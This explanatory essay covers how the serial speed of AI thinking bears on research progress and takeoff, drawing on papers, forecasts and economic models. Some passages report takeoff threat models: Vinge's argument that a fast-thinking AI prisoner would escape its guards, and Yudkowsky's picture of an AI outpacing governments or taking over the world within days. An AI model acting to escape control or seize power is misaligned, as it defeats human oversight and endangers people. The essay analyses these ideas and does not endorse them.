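We can roughly compare how many steps in a row brains and language models take per second by counting the steps in two-input operations. The following estimates depend heavily on how complicated a neuron is.

In the simplest case, a neuron adds up 1,000 weighted inputs and fires if the total is high enough. Sheffield and colleagues would count this as about ten operations in a row, since the gates that add the inputs can also multiply them by their weights. At 100 neural steps per second, the brain completes about 1,000 operations in a row each second.

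If a neuron does the work of an eight-layer network, and each layer adds up 1,000 inputs, a neural step contains 80 operations and the rate rises to 8,000 per second. If imitating the neuron takes ten consecutive runs of that network per step, one for each millisecond, the rate rises to 80,000 per second.

The corresponding rate for a language model is its depth times its tokens per second. DeepSeek R1 has 61 layers and represents each token with 7,168 numbers, so the formula gives a depth of about 5,200 for long texts. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token, which gives a depth of about 2,600. Each of the last three columns divides the model's rate by one of the three estimates for the brain.

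| Model and speed | Operations in a row per second | Simple neuron | Eight-layer neuron | Eight layers every millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 at 60 tokens per second | 310,000 | 310 | 39 | 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 at 700 tokens per second | 3.6 million | 3,600 | 460 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens per second | 44 million | 44,000 | 5,500 | 550 |

The leading models in late 2026 typically generate 60 tokens per second. At that speed, a model of this depth takes between 4 and about 300 times as many steps in a row per second as a brain. The ratio is higher on faster hardware and lower if neurons are more complicated. DeepMind's way of counting would roughly double the models' figures but add only a few operations per neuron.

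The models come out ahead even at the lowest ratio. But like the comparison of layers, this doesn't show that they finish a thought sooner, and many of a model's operations may contribute nothing to the answer. Multiplying depth by tokens per second also overstates how many steps the large model takes in services that use speculative decoding, because each of its passes can yield several tokens.

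### One long chain or many short attempts

If long chains matter in practice, a model should do better by thinking once at length than by making many short attempts with the same total number of tokens. The usual way to combine short attempts is majority voting, which picks the most common final answer.

Liu and colleagues review two studies that compared longer chains of reasoning with voting. Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck (2025) tested models on four sets of mathematics problems, ranging from school competitions to olympiads. For the same number of tokens, longer chains consistently beat voting. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Accuracy kept improving with longer chains until the model ran out of room for more text, while voting stopped helping.

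Counting tokens favours the long chain, however, because it ignores time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, measured both tokens and time on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With the model s1.1-32B, a single chain reached 83.3% with about 2,500 tokens, while voting needed about 22,000. But the single chain took 1.6 times as long because it advanced at only 22.7 tokens per second, while the short attempts ran side by side and shared each read of the model's weights.

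Going from one attempt to 16 raised the score by nearly 10 percentage points and took almost no extra time, but going from 16 to 64 added little. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, reached 80.1% within 30 seconds by voting. A single chain took 1.4 times as long to do about as well.

Longer chains barely helped Llama 3.1 8B, whose developers had not trained it for long reasoning. For that model, voting worked better than longer chains whether Wang and colleagues counted tokens or seconds. A model has to learn how to use extra steps, for example to check a result or try another approach. Otherwise it may repeat itself.

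Wang and colleagues got the best results within a time limit by running several chains at once and speeding up each one with speculative decoding. With this combination, s1.1-32B scored 82.3% in one minute, and a much smaller model with three billion weights scored 72.4% in ten seconds. These results suggest that a customer who needs a fast answer should use idle hardware for parallel attempts first, and that faster serial hardware would make longer chains relatively more useful.

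Voting among many attempts can't reliably find the right answer if a wrong answer is more common. If 30% of attempts reach the right answer and 40% make the same mistake, extra attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win. Many attempts are much more useful when a computer can check each one, as it can with a formal proof. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one correct answer.

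Running many short attempts in parallel doesn't replace a long chain of steps when each attempt has to guess the steps it has no time to work out, even if a checker recognizes every correct answer. Guessing 20 yes-or-no steps correctly takes about a million attempts on average, and guessing 100 takes about 10^30. Parallel attempts therefore work best on problems that a model can occasionally solve with a fairly short chain.

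### Chess engines

Chess programs provide an older comparison between more time and more processors. A program with one processor and twice as much time can do at least as well as one with two processors, because it can alternate between the two processors' steps and reach the same result. Two processors can't always match one that has twice the time, because some of its later steps may depend on earlier ones.

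In chess, this dependence comes from the way programs skip moves. Suppose a program has found that one move wins a pawn. It then examines a second move and finds a reply that wins a knight for the opponent. It can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies. If two processors examine the two moves at the same time, the one working on the second move doesn't yet have the result for the first, so it may spend time on replies that a single processor would have skipped.

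Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had 480 chess chips. Its designers estimated from indirect evidence that the chips worked at about 8% efficiency in positions full of forced exchanges and 12% in quieter ones, so together they were equivalent to a single chip running about 40 to 60 times as fast. Going from one chip to 480 takes about nine doublings of hardware, but it helped as much as doubling one chip's thinking time five or six times.

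## Does serial speed make a fast takeoff more likely?

Serial speed makes a fast takeoff more likely, but probably not in the way people first proposed. In the original argument, AIs design faster computers, run on them, and so design the next ones sooner, and this repeats without limit. This loop requires hardware's serial speed to keep rising, but clock rates have hardly risen since 2004.

A fixed speed advantage matters more. AIs that did research 100 times faster than people could finish a century's worth in a year if nothing else slowed them down. It might take 10,000 times as many AIs working at human speed to match that, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts.

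### The speed explosion

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that progress will speed up once minds smarter than people drive it. Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection. People solve many problems thousands of times faster, because they can simulate outcomes in their heads instead of living through them. Vinge expected computers to run such simulations much faster than people do, and to create even more intelligent machines on ever shorter timescales.

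Vinge also argued from speed alone that nobody could keep such a machine locked up. He said a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would surely find a way out within a few years of the prisoner's own time. Five years of the prisoner's thinking would take less than three minutes of the guards' time. Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman".

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had described a feedback loop in speed in 1985. At 17, Yudkowsky was asking a similar question: if computing speeds double every 18 months, what happens when computers do the research? Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, named the idea a "speed explosion" and quotes Yudkowsky's version of it from 1996. The argument needs four premises:

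1. Computing speed doubles after every two years of research at human speed.
2. AI reaches human level and takes over this research.
3. The AI runs on the computers it designs, so each doubling also doubles the speed of the researchers.
4. Nothing else slows the cycle down.

The first doubling then takes two years, the second one year and the third six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so speed would become infinite after four years.

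Leitl (1996) disputed the first premise at once. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a November 1996 post to a mailing list for futurists, Leitl replied that computer power was no longer doubling steadily and that memory bandwidth was hardly rising. Leitl was too early about clock rates, which kept climbing for another eight years, but slow memory did become one of the main limits on how fast a language model can generate text.

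Chalmers, a philosopher, distinguished the speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a more intelligent one. Either could happen without the other, but they would reinforce each other. Suppose two years of work at the machine's own pace always produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, which take just under four years, the machines are 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent. Chalmers accepted that the laws of physics would eventually stop this process, but thought the limits were probably far beyond human speed and intelligence.

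Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asked what a speed explosion would look like to those taking part. If a simulated society and its whole environment speed up together, outsiders see a change but the society's members don't, because their clocks speed up too. A mind gains an advantage when it speeds up relative to its surroundings, because it then has more time to think before the next event, such as a rival's move or a deadline.

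*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, summarises the book's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and does best on work that they can divide. A quality superintelligence can do things that people can't do in practice, however long they take. Bostrom thought that any of the three could eventually build the other two. On that view, a fast mind with no other advantage could still do the research needed to build a mind that is better in every way.

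### A head start or a feedback loop

A fixed speedup shortens the time each improvement takes without changing the shape of progress. Researchers who are ten times faster would need one year for an improvement that would take people ten. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that this alone could be dangerous, because each year would bring a decade of progress.

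In a feedback loop, each gain in speed shortens the wait for the next one. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. Growth can reach infinity by some date only if infinitely many trips happen before then, so generation times have to shrink towards zero quickly enough.

If each trip takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many trips fit into a finite time. But suppose the second generation of machines is twice as fast as the first, the third three times as fast, and so on. If the first trip takes two years, the next ones take 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, and the total grows without limit. If the speeds instead increase with the square of the generation number, to 4, 9 and 16 times the first and so on, infinitely many trips take only about 3.3 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out where the threshold between these cases lies.

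Every physical process takes some minimum time, and even a short fixed delay changes the result. The last column of this table adds three months of chip manufacturing to each trip, however fast the designers think.

| Doublings | Speed of the researchers | Time with no fixed delay | Time with three months in a factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 3 | 8 times | 3.5 years | 4.3 years |
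| 5 | 32 times | 3.9 years | 5.1 years |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 4.0 years | 6.5 years |
| 20 | 1 million times | 4.0 years | 9.0 years |

With the factory, the runaway growth settles into a doubling every three months. That is still a 16-fold gain each year, but three months is an optimistic assumption. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. They expect faster feedback from software because a company can put an improved AI to work on research almost immediately.

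Software can also create a feedback loop in speed. Ord discusses a suggestion by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that AI could redesign itself so that its successor trains and runs a little faster, and then repeat the process. Ord expects training time to eventually reach a minimum. Progress would therefore accelerate while the time per generation falls from human to machine timescales, continue at a steady but much higher growth rate once it stops falling, and finally level off as the AI approaches some other limit.

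In Ord's account of takeoff, serial speed partly determines how steep the fast phase is, but it doesn't have to keep growing for the takeoff to be quick by human standards.

### Serial causal depth

By 2013 Yudkowsky had given up the argument from faster chips, but still believed that fast thinking would matter a great deal. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) begins its discussion of speed by comparing the eleventh century with the twenty-first. Yudkowsky argues that the main difference is time, meaning the opportunity for events to happen one after another. Nobody could invent the transistor until somebody had discovered electricity and told them about it. Yudkowsky calls this opportunity serial causal depth, which is the same idea as the serial depth of a computation, applied to history.

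Yudkowsky then compared some of the longest chains of events on Earth with what one processor can do:

| Chain | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Generations in a person's line of descent since the Cambrian explosion, about 540 million years ago | 10^8 to 10^11 |
| Statements in a conversation that began 150,000 years ago and never stopped, with one every five seconds | 10^12 |
| Steps that a 2013 processor takes in one day | 10^14 |
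| Steps that it takes in one year | 10^16 |

A processor takes as many steps in a few minutes as there were statements in the whole conversation. But this comparison overstates the processor's advantage, as Yudkowsky partly acknowledged, because a step is a simple operation such as a multiplication, while a statement can carry a whole idea. It is fairer to ask how long a machine would take to write the statements. At 15 tokens each, a language model that writes 60 tokens per second would need about 8,000 years to write 10^12 of them, and one that writes 750 tokens per second would need about 630 years. People needed 150,000 years, so the models are roughly 20 and 240 times faster. These advantages are large, but they have little to do with the number of steps a processor takes in a day.

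Yudkowsky argued that research needs serial depth partly by citing Intel. The company spent about 17% of its sales on research and could have afforded twice as many researchers, but it did not double its research staff to try to produce new generations of chips twice as fast. Yudkowsky inferred that Intel expected its best future discoveries to depend on discoveries it had not made yet. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel may also have been waiting for discoveries by others.

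Even so, Yudkowsky concluded that growth in hardware speed was unlikely to be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion. New chip factories had barely raised serial speed since 2004. An AI would also gain more, and sooner, by improving its algorithms or spreading onto existing computers than by waiting for a new generation of chips.

Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to bring a large gain in effective speed, perhaps all at once. The first human-designed AI would probably take many unnecessary steps, and removing them would let it finish each thought sooner on the same hardware. People waste time in a similar way. Yudkowsky had taken 16 years to change position on this question and guessed that the change required about 20 days of sequential thought. By that estimate, someone who thought at the same speed but wasted no time could have changed position almost 300 times sooner.

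One objection is that the first advanced AI might need so much computing power that it thinks more slowly than people. Yudkowsky considered this possible but not reassuring, since an AI that needs vast amounts of hardware because of poor algorithms has more to gain from improving them. The objection is also weaker now, because the leading language models of late 2026 write much faster than people.

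A head start in speed also leaves people less time to react. Yudkowsky asked at what stage AI would start to outpace governments, which respond in weeks or months, and individuals, who respond in seconds or minutes. If an AI thinks 100 times faster than a person, it can do more than eight years' worth of human thinking in the month a government might take to respond.

### The sped-up dog

Vinge doubted that speed was the most important part of superintelligence. He asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists a similar objection by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, that a dog will never beat a decent human player at chess, however fast it thinks. Chalmers defined his terms so that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence.

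Whether speed helps a mind depends on whether it can accumulate results. Human researchers turn extra time into discoveries because they can write down a result and build on it later, as people have done for thousands of years. A dog can't do this, so it would have the same few thoughts over and over, even in a thousand years. The objection is therefore right about dogs, but the takeoff argument starts from a machine that can already do research.

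It is less clear whether time can make up for a lack of ability in minds that do accumulate results. Yudkowsky imagined an immortal person who can't understand linear algebra but has unlimited paper and patience. This person could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand, one step at a time, and write down von Neumann's answers while still not understanding linear algebra. For a takeoff, the answers matter more than who understands them. But somebody first has to know which steps to carry out.

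Claude Opus 5.5 gives much better answers when it reasons for longer, but longer reasoning barely helped Llama 3.1 8B, which had not learned to use it. Extra serial speed would give both models more reasoning steps in the same time, but it would do little to improve Llama's answers.

### One fast researcher or ten slow ones

As with chess programs, one person working at ten times normal speed can do nearly anything that ten people can do together, but ten people often can't match the one fast person. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once finish only a little sooner than one. The group must also spend time communicating.

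Groups do have some advantages, because their members know different things and try different approaches, while one researcher may spend ten years' worth of thinking on the same mistake. A fast machine could reduce this problem by varying its approach or by running from several starting points in turn.

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a large group against one strong mind is the 1999 chess game Kasparov versus the World. More than 50,000 people took part over the internet, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team and a fifth strong player advised it. Garry Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. The team played far better than any of its members could have alone, but it still lost, even though by Yudkowsky's rough count it had 10,000 times as many synapses as Kasparov.

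Yudkowsky noted in a footnote that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's discussion forums during the game, so he could see his opponents' reasoning without revealing his own. This undercuts much of the example. Most of the voters were also too weak to help with any given move, whereas copies of a strong AI would all be strong. The game shows that voting is a poor way to combine thousands of weak players with a few good ones, but it is little evidence of how well a thousand copies of Kasparov would have done.

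Yudkowsky thought the history of science pointed the same way. The number of scientists had grown enormously, yet science did not seem to advance much more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. An extra decade seemed to be worth far more than extra people. He considered several explanations, which have different implications for AI:

- Discoveries may depend on earlier discoveries, so that most of the additional scientists have nothing useful to do yet. Extra copies of an AI would then have the same trouble, and only speed would help.
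- Human institutions may be at fault. New ideas may have to wait for older scientists to retire, or researchers may hold back in a field that already has a famous leader. Copies of an AI might avoid these problems and work together much better than people do.

Yudkowsky leaned towards the second explanation. If he is right, evidence from human science leads us to underestimate what many copies of an AI could achieve, and running an AI faster has less of an advantage over running more copies.

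### The exponent for duplicated effort

Economists describe these losses with an exponent, usually written λ (lambda). Ord gives the standard equation, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ measures how productive each one is. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If λ is less than 1, some of their work overlaps or has to wait for other work, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, an effect economists call fishing out.

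Jones's equation treats all researchers as equally fast. Speed is easy to add. If everyone works s times faster, each calendar year contains s years of research, which happen one after another. The researchers duplicate each other's work no more than before. For N researchers at any given level of technology:

progress per year ∝ s × N^λ

With λ = 0.5, making every researcher 100 times faster gives 100 times the progress, while having 100 times as many researchers gives only 10 times the progress (√100).

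| λ | Progress with 100 times the copies | Copies needed to match a 100-fold speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.2 times | 100 million |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 10,000 |
| 0.75 | 32 times | 464 |
| 1 | 100 times | 100 |

Chan and colleagues observe that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if today's researchers worked a tenth as fast. The formula suggests that slower researchers would reduce progress more than fewer researchers would. With λ = 0.5, losing nine in ten researchers cuts the rate of progress to about a third, while slowing everyone down tenfold cuts it to a tenth.

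The formula leaves out everything a researcher has to wait for, so it applies only to the thinking part of research. It probably also overstates the benefit of very large numbers of copies, because under a power law each extra copy adds something, while no number of copies can shorten a chain of dependent steps.

### How large is λ?

Nobody has a reliable value of λ for AI research. The cleanest measurement of a comparable effect may be from chess machines. Deep Blue's designers estimated that its 480 chips together searched as well as one chip that was 40 to 60 times faster. Setting 480^λ equal to 40 to 60 gives a λ between 0.60 and 0.66. Chess search is a single, tightly connected job, whereas research includes many separate questions, which could make λ higher. But researchers communicate much more slowly than chips, which could make it lower.

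The history of science is consistent with almost any value of λ. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances from four published lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter assumed that the number of scientists grew in proportion to the number of scientific journals, which rose by about the same factor. Total output would then have stayed flat while the number of scientists grew at least a thousandfold. If nothing else had changed, λ would be close to zero.

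But problems also became harder over those two centuries. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, described how quickly this happened in that field. The first experiments, which won a Nobel Prize, only required attaching a few wires to a flake of the material. A few years later, a publishable experiment could require a clean stack of several different sheets with wires in exact positions. Jones's equation represents this growing difficulty with β, not λ. A λ near zero would imply that science could shrink to its size in the 1700s and keep up its pace, which the commenter also doubted.

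The number of scientists and the difficulty of their problems grew together, so the two exponents are hard to separate using a long historical record. Researchers would learn more from an experiment that gave the same problem to AI teams that were similar except in their speed and number of copies.

### When is speed worth its price?

Fast tokens cost more than slow ones, so a company with a fixed budget has to choose between speed and copies. Suppose a fast copy works s times as fast as a slow one, and each of its tokens costs c times as much. It costs s × c times as much per hour, because it also uses more tokens. The same money would therefore buy s × c slow copies, which together make (s × c)^λ times as much progress as one. The fast copy is the better buy if:

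s > (s × c)^λ

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the highest value of λ at which speed is worth buying:

λ < log s / log (s × c)

If fast and slow tokens cost the same, c is 1 and fast tokens are the better choice for any λ below 1. The table shows the formula's results for prices and costs from 2024 to 2026.

| Option | Speed gain | Price per token | Cost per hour | Speed wins if λ is below |
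|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in fast mode, February 2026 | 2.5 times | 6 times | 15 times | 0.34 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 in fast mode, November 2026 | 2.5 times | 2 times | 5 times | 0.57 |
| Serving fewer users per GPU, from Shan and colleagues' figures | 10 times | 30 times | 300 times | 0.40 |
| Speculative decoding for Llama 3.1 405B, from Erdil's figures | 2 times | 1.12 times | 2.2 times | 0.86 |

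At λ = 0.5, the 2026 price cut made one fast copy a slightly better buy than several slow ones. In February, a copy that was 2.5 times faster cost as much as 15 slow copies, which together make √15, or 3.9, times the progress of one, so the slow copies were better. In November, the same speedup cost only as much as five slow copies, which make 2.2 times the progress of one, so the fast copy was slightly better.

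These thresholds are a little too high, because faster writing does not speed up a whole task by the same factor. In Cerebras's tests with professional tasks, writing took up about 88% of the time. At that share, writing 2.5 times as fast would get the whole task done only 2.1 times as fast, which lowers the threshold for Claude Fable 5.2 from 0.57 to about 0.52.

A company with a fixed budget that can choose any speed should keep buying more until a further 1% of speed raises the price per token by (1 − λ)/λ percent. This is because 1% more speed raises progress by (1 − λ)%, after accounting for the company running fewer copies, while a 1% higher price per token lowers progress by λ%. The threshold is 1% for λ = 0.5, but only a third of a percent for λ = 0.75. Since the price climbs steeply as a model approaches its maximum speed, most research teams should stop well short of the maximum.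 They might still pay for maximum speed on the few tasks that hold up everything else.

### Speed inside the loop

Speed can also affect whether AI research accelerates. When researchers make AI more efficient, a company can run more copies on the same computers, make each copy faster, or do some of both. Jones's equation gives a different result for each choice.

Let A stand for efficiency, so that the same computers do A times as much AI work. The growth rate of A is its rate of progress divided by its current level:

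growth rate ∝ s × N^λ × A^(−β)

If all the gains go into copies, N grows in proportion to A and the growth rate scales as A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If all the gains go into speed, the growth rate scales as A^(1−β), so progress accelerates whenever β is less than 1.

In practice, the gains might be split between faster copies and more copies. Erdil estimated that a model's speed falls roughly with the square root of its size. If researchers get the same ability from a model a quarter of the size, each copy runs about twice as fast and the computers can run about twice as many copies. In that case s and N both grow with the square root of A, and the exponent is (1 + λ)/2 − β. The table uses λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, values chosen only to illustrate the difference.

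| Use of efficiency gains | Exponent | Growth rate after a 100-fold gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Only more copies | −0.1 | 0.63 times the original |
| Half speed, half copies | 0.15 | 2.0 times |
| Only faster copies | 0.4 | 6.3 times |

With the same researchers and equally difficult problems, progress slows down in the first case and speeds up in the other two. Serial speed can therefore make progress accelerate when it would otherwise have slowed down. This effect is temporary, because delays within and between chips set a maximum speed. Once speed reaches that maximum, further efficiency gains can only add copies, and progress keeps accelerating only if λ is greater than β.

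### What the takeoff models assume

Most recent models of takeoff do not track an AI's speed separately from the number of copies. Davidson and three economists published one such model in 2026, which starts when AI can do research as well as people. In Ord's account, these models multiply available computing power by the AI's efficiency to get total AI labour, then raise that total to the power λ. Doubling an AI's speed therefore has the same effect as doubling the number of copies. If λ is well below 1, this understates the effect of efficiency gains that make each copy faster.

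Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation that has published several such analyses. These analyses usually combine the two exponents into a single number, r, which equals λ/β. If r is greater than 1, progress accelerates after full automation, and if it is less than 1, progress fades. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which is greater than 1 in exactly the same cases.)

In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data. Chan and colleagues report their central estimates, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI research would be advancing at ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty is large.

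Research effort has grown mainly by adding people and computers, rather than by making people faster. If the published estimates of r describe the effect of adding copies, the equivalent value for added speed would be 1/β, or r divided by λ. With λ = 0.5, a range of 1.2 to 1.9 for r becomes 2.4 to 3.8. Runaway progress would then be more likely than it appears from the published figures, as long as AI can still get faster.

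A low λ can also slow a takeoff, even if r stays the same. When all the gains go into copies, the growth rate itself rises in proportion to λ − β. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged but halves this difference, so a tenfold acceleration takes twice as long from the same starting pace.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecast behind the scenario *AI 2027*, treats speed more explicitly. It defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI of which a company could run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power. Each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best programmer, but it doesn't have to write or think 30 times faster.

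The forecast then goes through three more milestones. For each one, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would take to reach the next without AI help, and how many times faster AI would make that progress.

| Milestone | Median date | Time to the next with people only | Speedup of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years, or none (15% chance) | 5 times |
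| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | – | 2,000 times |

The median takeoff lasts about a year, during which AI does what would have taken people more than a century. The ranges are very wide. For the last stage, the 80% interval for people working alone runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The forecast also includes the possibility that superintelligence arrives after 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the numbers are based heavily on intuition.

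Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that faster and more numerous coders would together make coding about 100 times faster, but research only five times faster. By Amdahl's law, a 100-fold speedup of coding alone would make research five times faster only if coding had taken up about 81% of the time. They expected some of the gain to come from reorganising the work, for example by setting priorities more flexibly when programming labour is no longer scarce.

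In December 2025 the same group replaced the forecast with a new model (AI Futures, 2025), which puts the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it predicts that AI will speed up research less before that point. Automation has moved quickly since then. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic in which the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

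The superhuman AI researcher in the 2025 forecast does a researcher's entire job 30 times faster and runs in 30 times as many copies. With λ = 0.5, the formula for thinking alone gives 30 × √30, or about 164 times the progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast 25 times, less than the 30 times that speed alone would give. Most of the difference comes from the parts of AI research that faster thinking does not shorten, such as running experiments on a limited number of chips.

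Pure mathematics has few such parts. A commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the forecast, imagined a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all working at 1,000 times normal speed, and expected progress to be more than 1,000 times faster. The formula also gives a speedup above 1,000 for any positive λ. Speed alone contributes a factor of 1,000, and a billion copies would multiply that by about 8 if λ were 0.1 and by more than 30,000 if λ were 0.5.

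## What keeps a fast thinker waiting?

A fast thinker waits mainly for experiments, equipment and other people. Mathematicians have little to wait for, while drug developers wait years for patients' results. AI research falls in between. Its experiments run on computers and can be quick, but they have to share a limited number of chips.

### "Thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism* (2008), he imagines that an AI smarter than any person appears on 12 February 2045, and predicts that not much would happen the next day. Some futurists expected such an AI to work out within hours how proteins fold, order custom proteins by email, and use them two days later to build microscopic machines.

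Kelly objects that nobody can discover how cells age by reading every existing paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. New data come from experiments, which take days, months or years when they involve living things. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about particles. Simulations don't remove the wait, because researchers have to check simulated cells against real ones, which grow at their usual pace.

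Amdahl's law gives the size of the effect. Research often alternates between thinking about what to try and waiting for the result, and only the thinking gets faster. The times in this table are round figures chosen for illustration:

| One round of work | Thinking | Waiting | Speedup if thinking is 100 times faster | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that a computer checks | 1 week | 1 hour | 63 times | 169 times |
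| Small AI experiment | 1 day | 6 hours | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| Test on growing cells | 1 week | 2 weeks | 1.49 times | 1.5 times |
| Large drug trial | 6 months | 3.5 years | 1.14 times | 1.14 times |

Outside mathematics, thinking 100 times faster already gives nearly all the benefit that any speedup could.

The table assumes that a fast thinker needs as many rounds as a slow one. With years of thinking time between results, a researcher could design better experiments and need fewer of them. A laboratory could also run experiments before knowing whether it will need them. Suppose a question takes ten experiments in a row, each with two possible results that decide what to test next. Running every experiment that might be needed at the same time would take 1,023 experiments instead of ten, but the laboratory would wait only once. This is practical only if the experiments are cheap and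 the later ones don't need anything that the earlier ones produce.

Kelly's conclusion that people needn't worry about a singularity in their lifetime doesn't follow from the argument. Slow experiments rule out a transformation in one day, but many rounds of experiments can fit into a few decades.

### Products and customers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader version of the objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products. Each stage has its own speed limit. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan compares AI to the electrification of factories, which required changes to how whole businesses worked. He also reports that about 40% of American adults use generative AI, but that people use it in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working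 hours.

Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. *Driving to Safety* (Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, 2016) shows why that is slow. Fatal crashes are so rare that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without one to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

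But 10,000 cars would need only about six weeks. This wait depends on throughput, so a company can shorten it by spending more. A test of whether a drug makes mice live longer can't be shortened this way, because using more mice does not make any of them age faster.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say these limits would remain even if AI improved itself, because AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it. They may well be right about the wider economy, but the limits are less of an obstacle to takeoff, since an AI company can use a new model in its own research long before any customer has reorganised a factory to use it.

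### Laboratories that close at night

In 2013, Yudkowsky proposed a test for what limits progress in a field. If a laboratory shuts down overnight so that its researchers can sleep, its equipment is not the limiting factor, and researchers who never slept would get results sooner. Most laboratories close at night, so Yudkowsky inferred that thought limits most research. High-energy physics and astronomy are exceptions, because researchers in those fields schedule every minute of equipment time. Astronomers who thought twice as fast might gain little, because they would still have to wait for the telescope.

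This test shows that a laboratory's equipment has spare throughput, but it reveals little about latency. Cells keep growing in an incubator after everyone has gone home, and many instruments collect data unattended all night. Even where the test works, it supports only a modest speedup. A laboratory open for eight hours a day could run three times as fast if it never closed, but that doesn't mean it could run 1,000 times as fast.

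Yudkowsky also argued that investment would shift to the bottleneck. Nobody can buy faster brains for researchers, so there has been little reason to build much faster instruments. Once machines think quickly, every hour of waiting wastes more thinking time, and companies will spend more to avoid it. He conceded that building new instruments takes longer than rewriting software, so it could still slow a takeoff.

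He preferred to picture a fast AI as a whole civilisation in a box with slow internet access, planning the quickest route to better tools. In a footnote, an AI that has taken over the world in four days complains that it waited 20,000 years of its own time for some proteins to arrive. It would have to think almost two million times faster than people do. At 100 times human speed, four days would feel like 13 months.

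Yudkowsky described a line of reasoning in which machines that could predict protein structures by thought alone would soon lead to molecular nanotechnology. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins, but molecular nanotechnology has not followed. AlphaFold 2 had also learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over five decades, so Kelly was right that the data had to come first. Once the data existed, though, a computer could often do in minutes what had taken a laboratory months or years.

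### Mathematics, drug trials and particle physics

Yudkowsky used theoretical mathematics as his example of a field with nothing to wait for. If he is right, AI should speed up mathematics sooner than fields that depend on experiments.

Two results from 2026 fit this well. In May, The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes the work.

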